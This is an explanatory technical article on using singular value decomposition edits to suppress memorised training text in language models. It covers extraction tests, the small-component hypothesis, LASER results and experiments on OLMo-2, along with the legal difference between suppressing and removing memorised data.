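# Low-rank SVD edits for suppressing memorised text in language models, and what they leave behind

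## What is memorised text, and what does an SVD edit do to a model?

Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. This is harmless when the passage is a software licence or a famous speech, but it can be a problem when the passage is a copyrighted song lyric or someone's personal details. Developers can try to prevent it by cleaning the data before training or by filtering the model's output afterwards. They can also change the trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to input.

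One of the simplest ways to change a model's weights uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. An SVD edit deletes some of those pieces, usually the smallest, from one or more of the model's weight matrices. It leaves everything else unchanged and requires no retraining. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried such an edit on OLMo-2, a family of language models with openly available training data, and it stopped most of the recitation they tested for. However, a model's weights can still contain a passage in some form after the model stops reciting it.

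### Next-token prediction and memorisation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always leads to the same output. Other rules pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives more varied text.

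In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in existing documents. It assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p, averaged over a huge number of positions. Most of what lowers this loss is general, such as grammar, common phrases, and the way an argument or a recipe usually continues. But a model with billions of weights can also lower it by fitting particular passages, especially those that occur many times in the training data, such as a lyric that hundreds of websites have copied.

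Memorised text is a training passage that a model continues word for word when given its opening. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can express the fact in many wordings, so the fact is not memorised text, even though the model got it from its training data. Memorisation can also be understood more broadly. *SoK*, a survey of the subject by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), covers facts, ideas, writing styles and several other things that a model can pick up from its training data. They describe memorisation roughly as learning with only a little generalisation, and acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between learning and memorising.

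### The greedy extraction test

Testers usually find memorised text by splitting a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. They give the model the prefix, decode greedily for as many tokens as the suffix has, and compare the output with the suffix. If every token matches, the passage counts as memorised. Merullo and colleagues used prefixes of 64 tokens and suffixes of 48, very roughly fifty and thirty-five words.

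To search a large corpus efficiently, they fed the model each whole passage at once and checked whether the most probable next token was the true one at each of the 48 suffix positions. This gives the same answer as generating the suffix by greedy decoding, but takes one pass through the model instead of 48. If the top prediction after the prefix is correct, greedy decoding produces the true first token of the suffix. The second prediction is then based on the same text in both methods, and so on to the end. They also discarded near-duplicates, such as standard comments in computer code, which would otherwise have inflated the number of memorised passages.

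Exact matches over 48 tokens can fall steeply after an edit even if the model still predicts the passages very well. Suppose an edited model predicts 90% of tokens correctly, assuming for simplicity that its errors are independent. It would get all 48 right with probability 0.9⁴⁸, or in fewer than one passage in a hundred. At 98% per token, it would do so in about 38% of passages. For this reason, some studies also count near-verbatim output and output from random sampling.

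The test can also wrongly count text as memorised, since a model may complete a list of the weekdays or a row of consecutive numbers without having stored that particular document. This is much less likely for a long passage of ordinary prose, which has too many plausible continuations for a model to infer the true one. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about long verbatim passages and arbitrary strings such as social security numbers.

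The survey's larger criticism of output tests is that they miss some of what a model has memorised. Everything a model retains about its training data must be somewhere in its weights, but listing all of it would amount to working out everything the model has learned. Researchers therefore measure what they can extract with known methods, which, in the survey's words, "inherently underestimates memorization". The result depends on both the prompt and the decoding rule. For example, the survey cites a finding that beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, extracts slightly more memorised text than greedy decoding.

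### The part of the model that the edit changes

OLMo-2, like most current language models, is a transformer, a stack of layers applied in sequence. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

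Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that a word can affect what the model predicts several sentences later. The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, handles each position separately and usually contains the larger share of the weights. In many current models it consists of three matrices. If x is the vector that the block reads, its output is

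FFN(x) = W_down ( g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

and the new residual stream is the old one plus FFN(x), apart from a rescaling step whose place varies between models. The up projection W_up and the gate projection W_gate each turn x into a longer vector of hidden units. In a model of this size x has about 4,000 entries and there are about 11,000 hidden units. The function g keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the gate decides how much of each hidden unit gets through. The down projection W_down then brings the result back to the width of the residual stream.

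In a simplified picture of recitation, the prefix produces a characteristic vector x, which activates certain hidden units, and the down projection then adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of the correct next token. A real passage may draw on many layers, and Merullo and colleagues suspect that memorisation in real models is spread widely and hard to pinpoint.

### Singular value decomposition and truncation

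SVD writes any matrix W as a sum:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term is a singular component, with an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a positive singular value sᵢ, which gives its strength. The directions are vectors of length one. All the input directions are at right angles to each other, as are all the output directions. By convention, the components are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. The number of terms, r, is the rank of the matrix. It can be no larger than the matrix's shorter side, which is about 4,000 for the projections above, and trained weight matrices generally reach or come close to that limit.

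When W acts on an input x, the sum becomes

Wx = s₁(v₁·x)u₁ + s₂(v₂·x)u₂ + … + sᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

Each component measures how far x points along its input direction, multiplies that by its singular value, and scales its output direction by the result. Truncation to rank k keeps the first k components and deletes the rest. The retained energy is the sum of the squares of the kept singular values divided by the sum of the squares of all of them.

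The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has two singular components. The first has singular value 4, and its input and output directions are both (1, 1)/√2. The second has singular value 2, and its directions are both (1, −1)/√2. The first component is the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), the second is the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and they add up to the original. An edit that keeps only the first component retains 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the energy. It deletes half of the components but only a fifth of the energy, and these two fractions can differ much more in a large matrix.

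| Input | Output of the full matrix | Output after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

The edit doesn't change the output for inputs along (1, 1). The input (1, −1), which used to give (2, −2), now gives (0, 0). The last two rows are more typical, since most inputs are mixtures of these two directions. Each mixture loses the part of its output that came through the second component, so (1, 0) and (0, 1), which had different outputs under the full matrix, now have the same output.

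The truncated matrix is the closest to W of all matrices of rank k or less, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This result is the Eckart–Young theorem. The sum equals the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values, which is 2² = 4 in the example. Keeping the top row (3, 1) and setting the bottom row to zero also gives a rank-one matrix, but its squared difference from W is 10. This accuracy made truncation attractive for compression before anyone used it to suppress recitation. A 4,000 by 11,000 matrix has 44 million entries, while 2,000 of its singular components take only about 30 million numbers to store.

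"Best" here means closest to the original matrix entry by entry, which is a poor guide to the model's behaviour. The squared error in the output for an input x is the sum of sᵢ²(vᵢ·x)² over the deleted components, so it depends on the direction of x. If a model's inputs were spread evenly over all directions, the smallest components would also matter least on average, but real activations heavily favour some directions. In the example, the "best" rank-one approximation would be useless for an application that depended on telling (1, 0) from (0, 1).

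The effect also depends on which of the three projections the edit truncates. Deleting a component of the down projection removes one direction in which the block can write to the residual stream. Deleting one from the up projection removes one direction that the block can read. Truncating the gate has a less contained effect because it changes how strongly each hidden unit is scaled, which alters signals from intact components of the up projection.

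### Suppression and removal

An SVD edit suppresses a passage when the model recited it before the edit but no longer does under the test applied, here the greedy test. Removal is a much stronger condition, which requires the edited model to hold no more information about the passage than a model that never trained on it.

An edit can suppress memorised text with only a small change to the model's output probabilities, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If the edit lowers the probability of the memorised token from 60% to 30% while a rival rises to 35%, the model outputs the rival, and the rest of the passage may well diverge from the memorised text. The memorised token still ranks second in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and anyone with access to the probabilities can see this.

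The residual stream is another reason for caution, because it carries a block's input on to later layers. Suppose the small matrix from the example is a whole feed-forward block. For the input (1, −1), the full matrix adds (2, −2) to the stream, which becomes (3, −3). The truncated matrix adds nothing, so the stream stays at (1, −1). The edit has destroyed this block's response, and no prompt can recover it from this matrix. But later layers still receive the input that triggered the response, and if one of them also holds part of the passage, it can still respond to that input. Experiments are needed to determine whether later layers in real models can reproduce memorised text this way.

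A model can predict much of a passage without having memorised it. Even if a particular news report was not in its training data, a model will still predict many of the words, because news reports resemble each other and some of the quotations may appear elsewhere in its training data. An edited model should therefore be compared with a counterfactual model, trained on the same data without the passage. Hartmann and colleagues use this comparison to define evidence of memorisation. If an attack recovers information about a record from the original model but fails on the counterfactual model, the original had memorised the record. After a successful removal, an attack should recover no more from the edited model than from the counterfactual one. Since training a large model twice is expensive, researchers often have to use smaller models, or similar passages that were not in the training data.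 The second substitute is weaker, because the unseen passages may be harder or easier to predict.

Researchers can test for a memorised passage in three ways besides repeating the original prompt. They can alter the prompt, for example by starting the prefix a few words earlier or later, and see whether the passage returns. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict properties such as whether a passage was in the training data. They can also test relearning by training the edited model further and measuring how quickly the passage returns. Each test needs a control. A probe may detect the style of the passages rather than anything the model has stored about them. Further training on the passage itself would teach it to any model, so relearning is evidence of a trace only if the edited model learns the passage faster than a model that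 had never trained on it. Recovery after training on unrelated text is stronger evidence, because that text could not have taught the model the passage.

A positive result in any of these tests, with a proper control, shows that the passage has not been removed, but a negative result rules out only the recovery method tested. Merullo and colleagues write that they "make no claims about fully removing memories from models", and they expect that suppressed text would tend to resurface after further training or other disturbances of the weights.

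The distinction matters in law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, within limits, to have their personal data erased, and a model that has merely stopped printing the data may still contain them. In copyright, a German court has treated text held in the weights as a copy in its own right. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics and won most of its case on 11 November 2025. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that the lyrics are reproducibly fixed in the parameters of the models 4 and 4o. It compares this with MP3 compression and with JPEG files whose information is scattered, and it does not require anyone to identify a separate record of each lyric. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according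 to the law firm MME (2026), and *KI-Urteil* (2026), published by the music site laut.de on 31 July 2026, reported that the appeal was still running. Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. Förster (2026) lists both approval and the objection that parameters represent no particular work, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* contrasts it with a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store protected works in its weights. The Munich order separately forbids copying in the model and copying in the output. Suppression addresses copying in the output, but whether it could satisfy the ban on copying in the model is open, since the court inferred that the lyrics were in the model from the output of a few simple prompts and did not consider an edited model.

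## Why might memorised text depend on the small singular components?

An SVD edit selects components by size alone, so it can suppress recitation without harming the model's other abilities only if memorised text depends on small components more than those abilities do. Merullo and colleagues hypothesised that the largest components may hold general patterns, while the smaller ones may hold directions that the model uses for recitation.

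Memorised text may depend on the small singular components because of how training changes a weight matrix W. Suppose that W receives an input x, and let δ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of Wx. The gradient for W is then δxᵀ, which has the same form as a singular component. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient at every step. When thousands of documents contain the same pattern, their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change. A passage from a single document contributes only a few updates, in directions that little other text shares. Training should therefore produce some large components for shared patterns and many small ones for individual passages.

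Large singular values may also grow faster than small ones during training. Theorists had shown this in deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear functions in between. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports the same tendency in practical networks for images, speech and text. This doctoral thesis includes a 2024 paper by Yunis and colleagues, which Merullo and colleagues cite for the hypothesis.

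### A toy memory

A matrix that stores three associations shows what the hypothesis would mean for truncation:

W = 10u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ

The sum is an SVD of W. Each input direction v represents a prefix, and the matching output direction u represents the token that should follow it. The first association appeared ten times as often in training as each of the other two, and for simplicity its strength is also ten times as large.

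A token's score is the dot product of its output direction with Wx. For the input v₂, Wx is u₂, so the second token scores 1, the others score 0, and greedy decoding correctly picks the second. Truncating W to rank one leaves only 10u₁v₁ᵀ. The input v₁ still gives 10u₁, but v₂ and v₃ now give zero, so all three tokens tie on those inputs. The edit deletes both rare associations but keeps 100/102, or 98%, of the energy.

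The frequent association in this example could be memorised text rather than general knowledge. If v₁ is the opening of a widely copied lyric, truncation keeps the lyric and deletes the two rare associations, whatever they are. If the small-component hypothesis is right, an SVD edit should therefore work worst on heavily repeated text, which models are also especially likely to memorise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repetition protects a passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Updates from other training data tended to work against the heavily duplicated passages, as did weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. The model kept these passages anyway, presumably because they kept appearing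 in the training data. Rare memorised passages faced less opposition, which may be why a few exposures were enough. The study examined training updates rather than singular values, so the idea that repeated passages end up in large components is still an inference.

The toy memory has another awkward property, which is that its two small components have no unique directions. Define

a = (v₂ + v₃)/√2, b = (v₂ − v₃)/√2, c = (u₂ + u₃)/√2, d = (u₂ − u₃)/√2.

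Multiplying out shows that caᵀ + dbᵀ = u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ. Both decompositions are valid, and a program could return either. If it returns the original directions, truncating W to rank two keeps one rare association and removes the other. If it returns the mixed directions and the edit keeps caᵀ, the input v₂ gives (u₂ + u₃)/2, so the right token ties with a wrong one.

Singular values in a trained model are unlikely to be exactly equal, but nearly equal values cause almost the same problem. If two components have singular values of 1.01 and 1.00, adding noise of 0.02 that links each input direction to the other's output direction turns the singular directions by about 38 degrees. A large weight matrix has thousands of singular values, many of them close together, so a small component is usually an arbitrary mixture of its neighbours. The space spanned by a group of components is much more stable,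 provided that a clear gap separates the group from the rest. Testing what a model loses when the bottom half of a matrix's components is removed therefore makes much more sense than looking for a single small component that holds a particular poem.

### How much a truncated matrix can store

The toy memory needs one component per association. Real matrices can hold far more associations than they have components if the associations overlap, and two groups worked out the limit in 2026. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied a d × d matrix that must match p random input vectors to p random output vectors. An association counts as stored if the correct output scores higher than every other output. For large d, the greatest possible p satisfies

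p log p ≈ d²/2,

with natural logarithms. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved this limit. For d = 4,000 it gives about 600,000 associations, or 150 for every singular component. With that much overlap, no component can belong to a single association.

Giorlandino and colleagues also calculated how the limit falls when the matrix has a lower rank. Halving the rank lowers the d²/2 limit by only about a tenth, and quartering it lowers the limit to about 0.31d². In the example with d = 4,000, these limits allow roughly 550,000 and 390,000 associations. They proved the reduced limits for a simplified problem in which each input has its own set of competing outputs, and their simulations of the original problem agree. A half-rank matrix thus has plenty of room for memorised text, so a lack of capacity alone doesn't explain why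 an edit that halves the rank would stop recitation.

However, these limits apply to the best matrix of a given rank, and a truncated matrix is rarely the best one. Training adjusted all the components together, but the edit deletes some without readjusting the others. How much this matters probably depends on how close the memory is to its limit. Giorlandino and colleagues found that in an optimal memory near its limit, the correct output scores only just higher than its strongest competitor. A slight loss of score could then change many answers at once. Adding up one outer product per association, as in the toy memory, gives much more variable scores and reaches its limit at p log p ≈ d²/8, a quarter of the optimal value.

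Barnfield and colleagues also studied memories that hold too many associations to retrieve all of them correctly. In such a memory, the right output can rank near the top without ranking first. Truncation may overload a memory in the same way, though this is an inference from their result. If it does, the edited model could fail the greedy test on a passage while the passage's tokens remain among the leading candidates.

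Neither theory accounts for frequency, since both treat every association equally. The link between rarity and small singular values may depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared Muon with the widely used Adam. Muon produced a more even spectrum of singular values and learned rare classes better. The paper also proves that, in a one-layer memory, Muon learns frequent and rare classes about equally well, whereas Adam can leave large differences between them. If the same holds in a full language model, truncation should separate rare from common text less cleanly after training with Muon.

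### Networks trained on random labels

Much of the older evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers give some or all of the training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with several networks and found that they learned shared features first. Before the networks memorised the random labels, they assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true classes, despite being trained on the wrong ones. The memorisation happened mostly in the deeper layers. This fits the idea that networks learn shared patterns first, but Stephenson and colleagues did not locate the memorised labels among the singular components of the weights.

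The 2024 work in Yunis's thesis did examine the weights. Yunis and colleagues trained three kinds of network on true and on random labels and compared the effective rank of their matrices, defined as

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = sᵢ/(s₁ + … + sᵣ).

Effective rank is low when a few singular values dominate and high when they are all similar. The toy memory, with singular values 10, 1 and 1, has an effective rank of 0.57, while three equal values would give 1.10. The middle layers had a higher effective rank after training on random labels than after training on true ones. This difference was clear in a plain feed-forward network, and similar but weaker in a convolutional network and a recurrent one.

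In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues deleted either the larger or the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. The networks, including a small language model, performed almost as well without the smaller half. Together, the two results make it plausible that memorisation spreads weight over more components and that general performance relies mainly on the large ones. However, the rank comparison was between two different networks, so it doesn't show which components hold the memorised labels in a single network that has learned both a rule and its exceptions. Yunis and colleagues also remark that language modelling may need some memorisation of rare words, so a low-rank solution may be impossible there.

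Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) had already tested this more directly in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained image classifiers with different shares of shuffled labels, then deleted singular components, starting with the smallest. In one convolutional layer trained on correct labels, they could delete about 90% of the components before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. With fully random labels, it fell after about 30%. The memorised labels therefore depended on much more of the spectrum than the general rule did, and were mainly in the middle of it. The very smallest components held nothing useful in either case and still looked like parts of a random matrix, apparently left over from the random initial weights.

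In another network, trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the components from the hidden layers improved accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%. The improvement vanished when the researchers trained the network for much longer than it needed to fit the labels. By then, the rule and the exceptions had mixed across the spectrum, so no cut-off could separate them.

Language models differ from these classifiers in their smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of BERT (a model trained to fill in missing words), a Pythia model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the range expected for a random matrix. In several feed-forward matrices, some values fell below this range, and their input directions lined up unusually well with the main directions of the activations entering the layer. The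 pattern appeared in Pythia's up and down projections, and in Llama's gate and up projections but not its down projection. Small components in these matrices therefore hold something the model learned. Deleting them raised perplexity, and deleting them after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) did considerably more damage.

These small components could hold memorised text, but the analysis does not show that they do, and the damage from deleting them shows that they also hold other things. The evidence on timing is ambiguous too. In Pythia, the smallest components became aligned only late in pretraining, which would fit a model that learns common patterns first and particular passages later. Yet *Don't Forget!* found that a large share of memorisation in Pythia happens very early, before basic generalisation. Merullo and colleagues also compared memorised with ordinary text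 in OLMo-2 and found that the difference did not vary consistently with the size of the SVD components.

### LASER

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting most of the components of a single matrix can make a language model answer factual questions more accurately, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Their method, Layer-Selective Rank Reduction (LASER), is an SVD edit with three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the maximum rank to keep. For each model and task, they searched the input and output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in all layers, keeping from 90% down to 1% of the maximum rank. They chose the best edit on a fifth of the questions and measured its accuracy on the rest. They did no further training.

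The three models were RoBERTa, which fills in missing words; GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters; and the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives their accuracy in per cent before and after the best edit. The last column describes that edit for GPT-J, whose 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27. The best edit in GPT-J was always to the input matrix, which serves as the up projection.

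| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 | Layer and rank kept in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts about people, places and things) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 27, 1% |
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27, 10% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 24, 1% |
| Gender of a person from a short biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 14, 1% |
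| Profession from a short biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 18, 1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 7, 80% |
| Epistemic reasoning (inferences about beliefs) | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 26, 1% |
| WikidataQA (completing factual statements) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27, 1% |

Each "after" figure comes from the best edit for that task, so the figures describe different edited models. Most of the gains in GPT-J and Llama 2 came from late layers, and truncating early feed-forward matrices in GPT-J usually made its answers worse. Truncating attention matrices brought smaller gains. On CounterFact, the best single edit kept about 40 of 4,096 components in one matrix, and combining edits to several layers raised GPT-J's accuracy further, to 29.2%. Truncating an input matrix made GPT-J slightly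 worse at general prediction, raising its perplexity on text from its training collection, the Pile, from 4.8 to 5.0.

Sharma and colleagues then counted how often each CounterFact fact occurred in the Pile by looking for texts that mention both its subject and its answer. The rarest facts gained the most from truncation. The opposite happens in the toy memory, where truncation deletes rare associations and leaves the frequent one. If GPT-J had stored its rare facts in the small components of the truncated matrix, deleting 99% of the components should have made those facts harder to elicit.

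This is a serious problem for a simple version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't settle whether memorised text depends on the small components. The facts in CounterFact differ from memorised text because GPT-J only had to produce one correct token, whereas recitation requires dozens in a row. The edited matrix was also only one of many, and the fact may have been in another layer. Sharma and colleagues also chose each edit because it improved the answers, so the results can't show what a typical truncation does to rare facts.

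To find out what the deleted components contributed, Sharma and colleagues reversed the edit, keeping only the small components. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model gave either a very common word such as "the" or "of", or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as a different language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue. They suggested that the matrix holds several conflicting responses, which together produce a generic word when all the components are present. Deleting the small components would then allow the model to give the right answer. They did not explain why training would put the conflicting responses into small components, or why this happens mainly in late layers.

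Staats and colleagues suggested instead in 2024 that training a model to follow human preferences can harm some of its abilities, and that deleting small components may undo part of that harm. This can't be the whole explanation, because LASER also improved GPT-J, which had only been pretrained.

### Generic words in small components

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose more specifically that the deleted components mostly promote words that are likely in almost any context. For example, "the" is likely to follow "in" whatever the sentence is about. Chen and colleagues call this a distributional association and contrast it with predictions that combine information from several earlier words. They gave the prompt "Madrid is located in" to Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. A LASER edit lowered the probability of "the" from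 49.9% to 2.7% and raised that of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0%.

The original model already contained the fact, since it continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", while the edited model continued it with just "Spain". Chen and colleagues point out that a better prompt, "Madrid is located in the country of", gets the answer from the unedited model. On this account, LASER makes facts easier to elicit by weakening a competing word, and the facts need not be in the deleted components.

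They also trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences to see how such a division could arise. A trigger token was followed half the time by a target that the model could predict from earlier in the sequence, and otherwise by a generic token that was the same in every sequence. The second feed-forward block learned to predict the generic token, and attention learned to find the target. When the researchers removed that feed-forward block, the model gave the target a probability of about 98%. Their analysis of the first training step suggests that the division arises because the feed-forward block needs only the trigger to predict the generic token and can learn this from relatively few examples, while the signal reaching attention is much noisier.

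This experiment explains why a late feed-forward block might be a good place to cut, but not why the generic word would end up in small components. To explain the latter, Chen and colleagues analysed a single matrix trained on two inputs, each with its own correct output and a shared generic one. They proved that, after long training, the full matrix predicts the generic output as often as it occurred in the data, while its rank-one truncation almost always predicts the correct output. In their experiments with more inputs, the generic output again occupied the smallest non-zero component.

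A small example makes this less surprising. Let the columns of a matrix be the scores that it gives for inputs A and B. Its rows stand for A's correct output, B's correct output and the generic one:

(3, −5)
(−5, 3)
(2, 2)

For input A, the scores are 3, −5 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 73%, nearly 0% and 27%. The larger component has singular value 8 and distinguishes A from B. It has to be large because B's output never follows A, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The generic output follows both inputs, so it belongs to the component they share, whose singular value is only about 3.5. Deleting that component changes the scores for A to 4, −4 and 0, which raises the probability of the correct output to about 98% and lowers that of the generic one to less than 2%.

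The size of a component depends both on how often a pattern appeared in training and on how sharply the model has to distinguish one input from another. The toy memory leaves out the second factor because its three associations have nothing in common, so it makes the link between frequency and size look tighter than it is.

Weakening generic words also does not always improve accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, truncation raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 percentage points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight.

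This account suggests another way an SVD edit could stop a model from reciting memorised text. A long passage is full of words like "the" and "of", and the greedy test requires the model to reproduce every one. If a training document read "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", an edited model that continued "Madrid is located in" with "Spain" would fail on the first token, even though the edit had made the most distinctive word in the passage more likely. Merullo and colleagues mention that low-rank truncation is known to produce text with missing function words. None of these studies measured how much of the drop in recitation comes from such substitutions, so their importance for memorised passages is inferred from the experiments on facts.

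## How much recitation does an SVD edit stop?

Merullo and colleagues published the main direct test of an SVD edit on memorised text in October 2025. Their paper was about the K-FAC edit, which deletes the weight components with the lowest estimated average curvature, and included the SVD edit for comparison. On the larger of their two language models, the SVD edit cut exact recitation of one set of passages from 99.9% to 3.0%, about as far as the K-FAC edit did. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

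### The test passages

Merullo and colleagues edited the 7-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. They took their longer test passages from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code and other documents used to train the OLMo models. As before, the prefixes were 64 tokens long and the suffixes 48, although one sentence of the paper reverses these lengths. For the 7B model, they collected 1,000 memorised passages, using half to train and tune the edits and the other half for validation.

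Another dataset contained 512 historical quotes that the 7B model could complete. For each quote, the suffix was only the last eight tokens, and the prefix was everything before them. The quotes were used only for validation, to test whether an edit also suppresses memorised text that wasn't used to design it.

The unedited 7B model recites 99.9% of both sets because Merullo and colleagues selected text that it recites, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Dolma the model has memorised. They also chose both sets before editing the model, so the test would miss any passage that only the edited model recites.

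Scores on the two sets are hard to compare, because reciting a quote takes only eight correct tokens, while reciting a suffix from the other set takes 48. If an edited model had the same independent chance of getting each token right, a model that recited 3% of the 48-token suffixes would recite 56% of the eight-token ones. Real errors are not independent, but a higher score on the quotes doesn't by itself mean that the edit suppressed them less effectively. Comparing two edits on the same set avoids this problem.

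The paper prints the model's continuations of ten randomly selected memorised prefixes from the Dolma set. They include a page of Spanish verb forms, a list of HTML tags, a Swedish postal address, a poem by Emily Dickinson and two Bible verses. Another is a row of regularly spaced numbers, which a model could partly continue without having memorised the page. The set probably contains much standard web text, so a score on it may not predict well how an edit would affect recitation of novels or song lyrics.

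### The edit to layer 21

The best SVD edit that Merullo and colleagues found for the 7B model changes a single feed-forward block, in layer 21. They seem to count layers from zero, as they clearly do for an image model in the same paper, which would make this the 22nd of 32. Each of the block's three projections has at most 4,096 singular components. The edit deletes the smallest 50% of them from the gate and the smallest 0.5% from the up and down projections:

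| Matrix | Size | Components deleted | Components left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | 11,008 × 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Up projection | 11,008 × 4,096 | about 20 | about 4,076 |
| Down projection | 4,096 × 11,008 | about 20 | about 4,076 |

The three matrices hold about 135 million weights, just under 2% of the model. The deleted components are about half a percent of the singular components in the model's feed-forward blocks.

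The edit mostly changes the gate, so the block still extracts nearly the same information but weights its hidden units differently. This happens at every token, whether or not the model has memorised the text.

The choice of the gate fits one result of the earlier comparison between memorised and ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the model, but larger and smaller components differed strongly around layer 20, in the gate projection only.

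There is some doubt about how severe the edit to the up and down projections was. Merullo and colleagues call 0.5% and 50% "pruning ratios", which would normally mean the share deleted, and they describe the method as truncating the bottom k% of the singular values. But some work on truncation, including LASER, specifies the share to keep. The gate would lose half of its components either way, but if 0.5% is the share kept, the up and down projections would be left with only about 20 components each. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 18%, which is surprisingly large if only 0.5% of their components were deleted. When Sharma and colleagues truncated an input matrix in GPT-J, its perplexity rose by only about 4%. The models and test texts differ, so this comparison is only a reason to check the setting before repeating the experiment.

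### Recitation and perplexity after the edit

The table shows how much each model recited exactly and its perplexity on ordinary text from a sample of the Pile. BSN stands for BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns, from examples of the text to be forgotten, which individual weights to switch off.

| Model | Edit | Dolma passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
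| OLMo-2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| OLMo-2 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 7B | BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| OLMo-2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| OLMo-2 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| OLMo-2 1B | BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

After the SVD edit, the 7B model still recited 15 of the 500 validation passages (3.0%). With a sample this small, the true rate for similar passages could plausibly be between about 2% and 5%. The K-FAC edit left two more passages intact (3.4%), so the difference between the two methods on Dolma could be due to chance. BSN left about twice as many intact as the SVD edit. The gap on the quotes is much larger, too large to be due to chance.

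A perplexity of 19.04 means that the unedited 7B model gives the correct next token a probability of about 5.3% on (geometric) average. The SVD edit lowers this to about 4.4%. The unedited 1B model, which has about a seventh as many parameters, has a perplexity of 23.19 on the same text, so the edit removes more than four-fifths of the 7B model's lead in average loss. Smaller models also tend to memorise less, so it would be useful to know how many of the 7B model's passages the unedited 1B model recites, but Merullo and colleagues don't report this.

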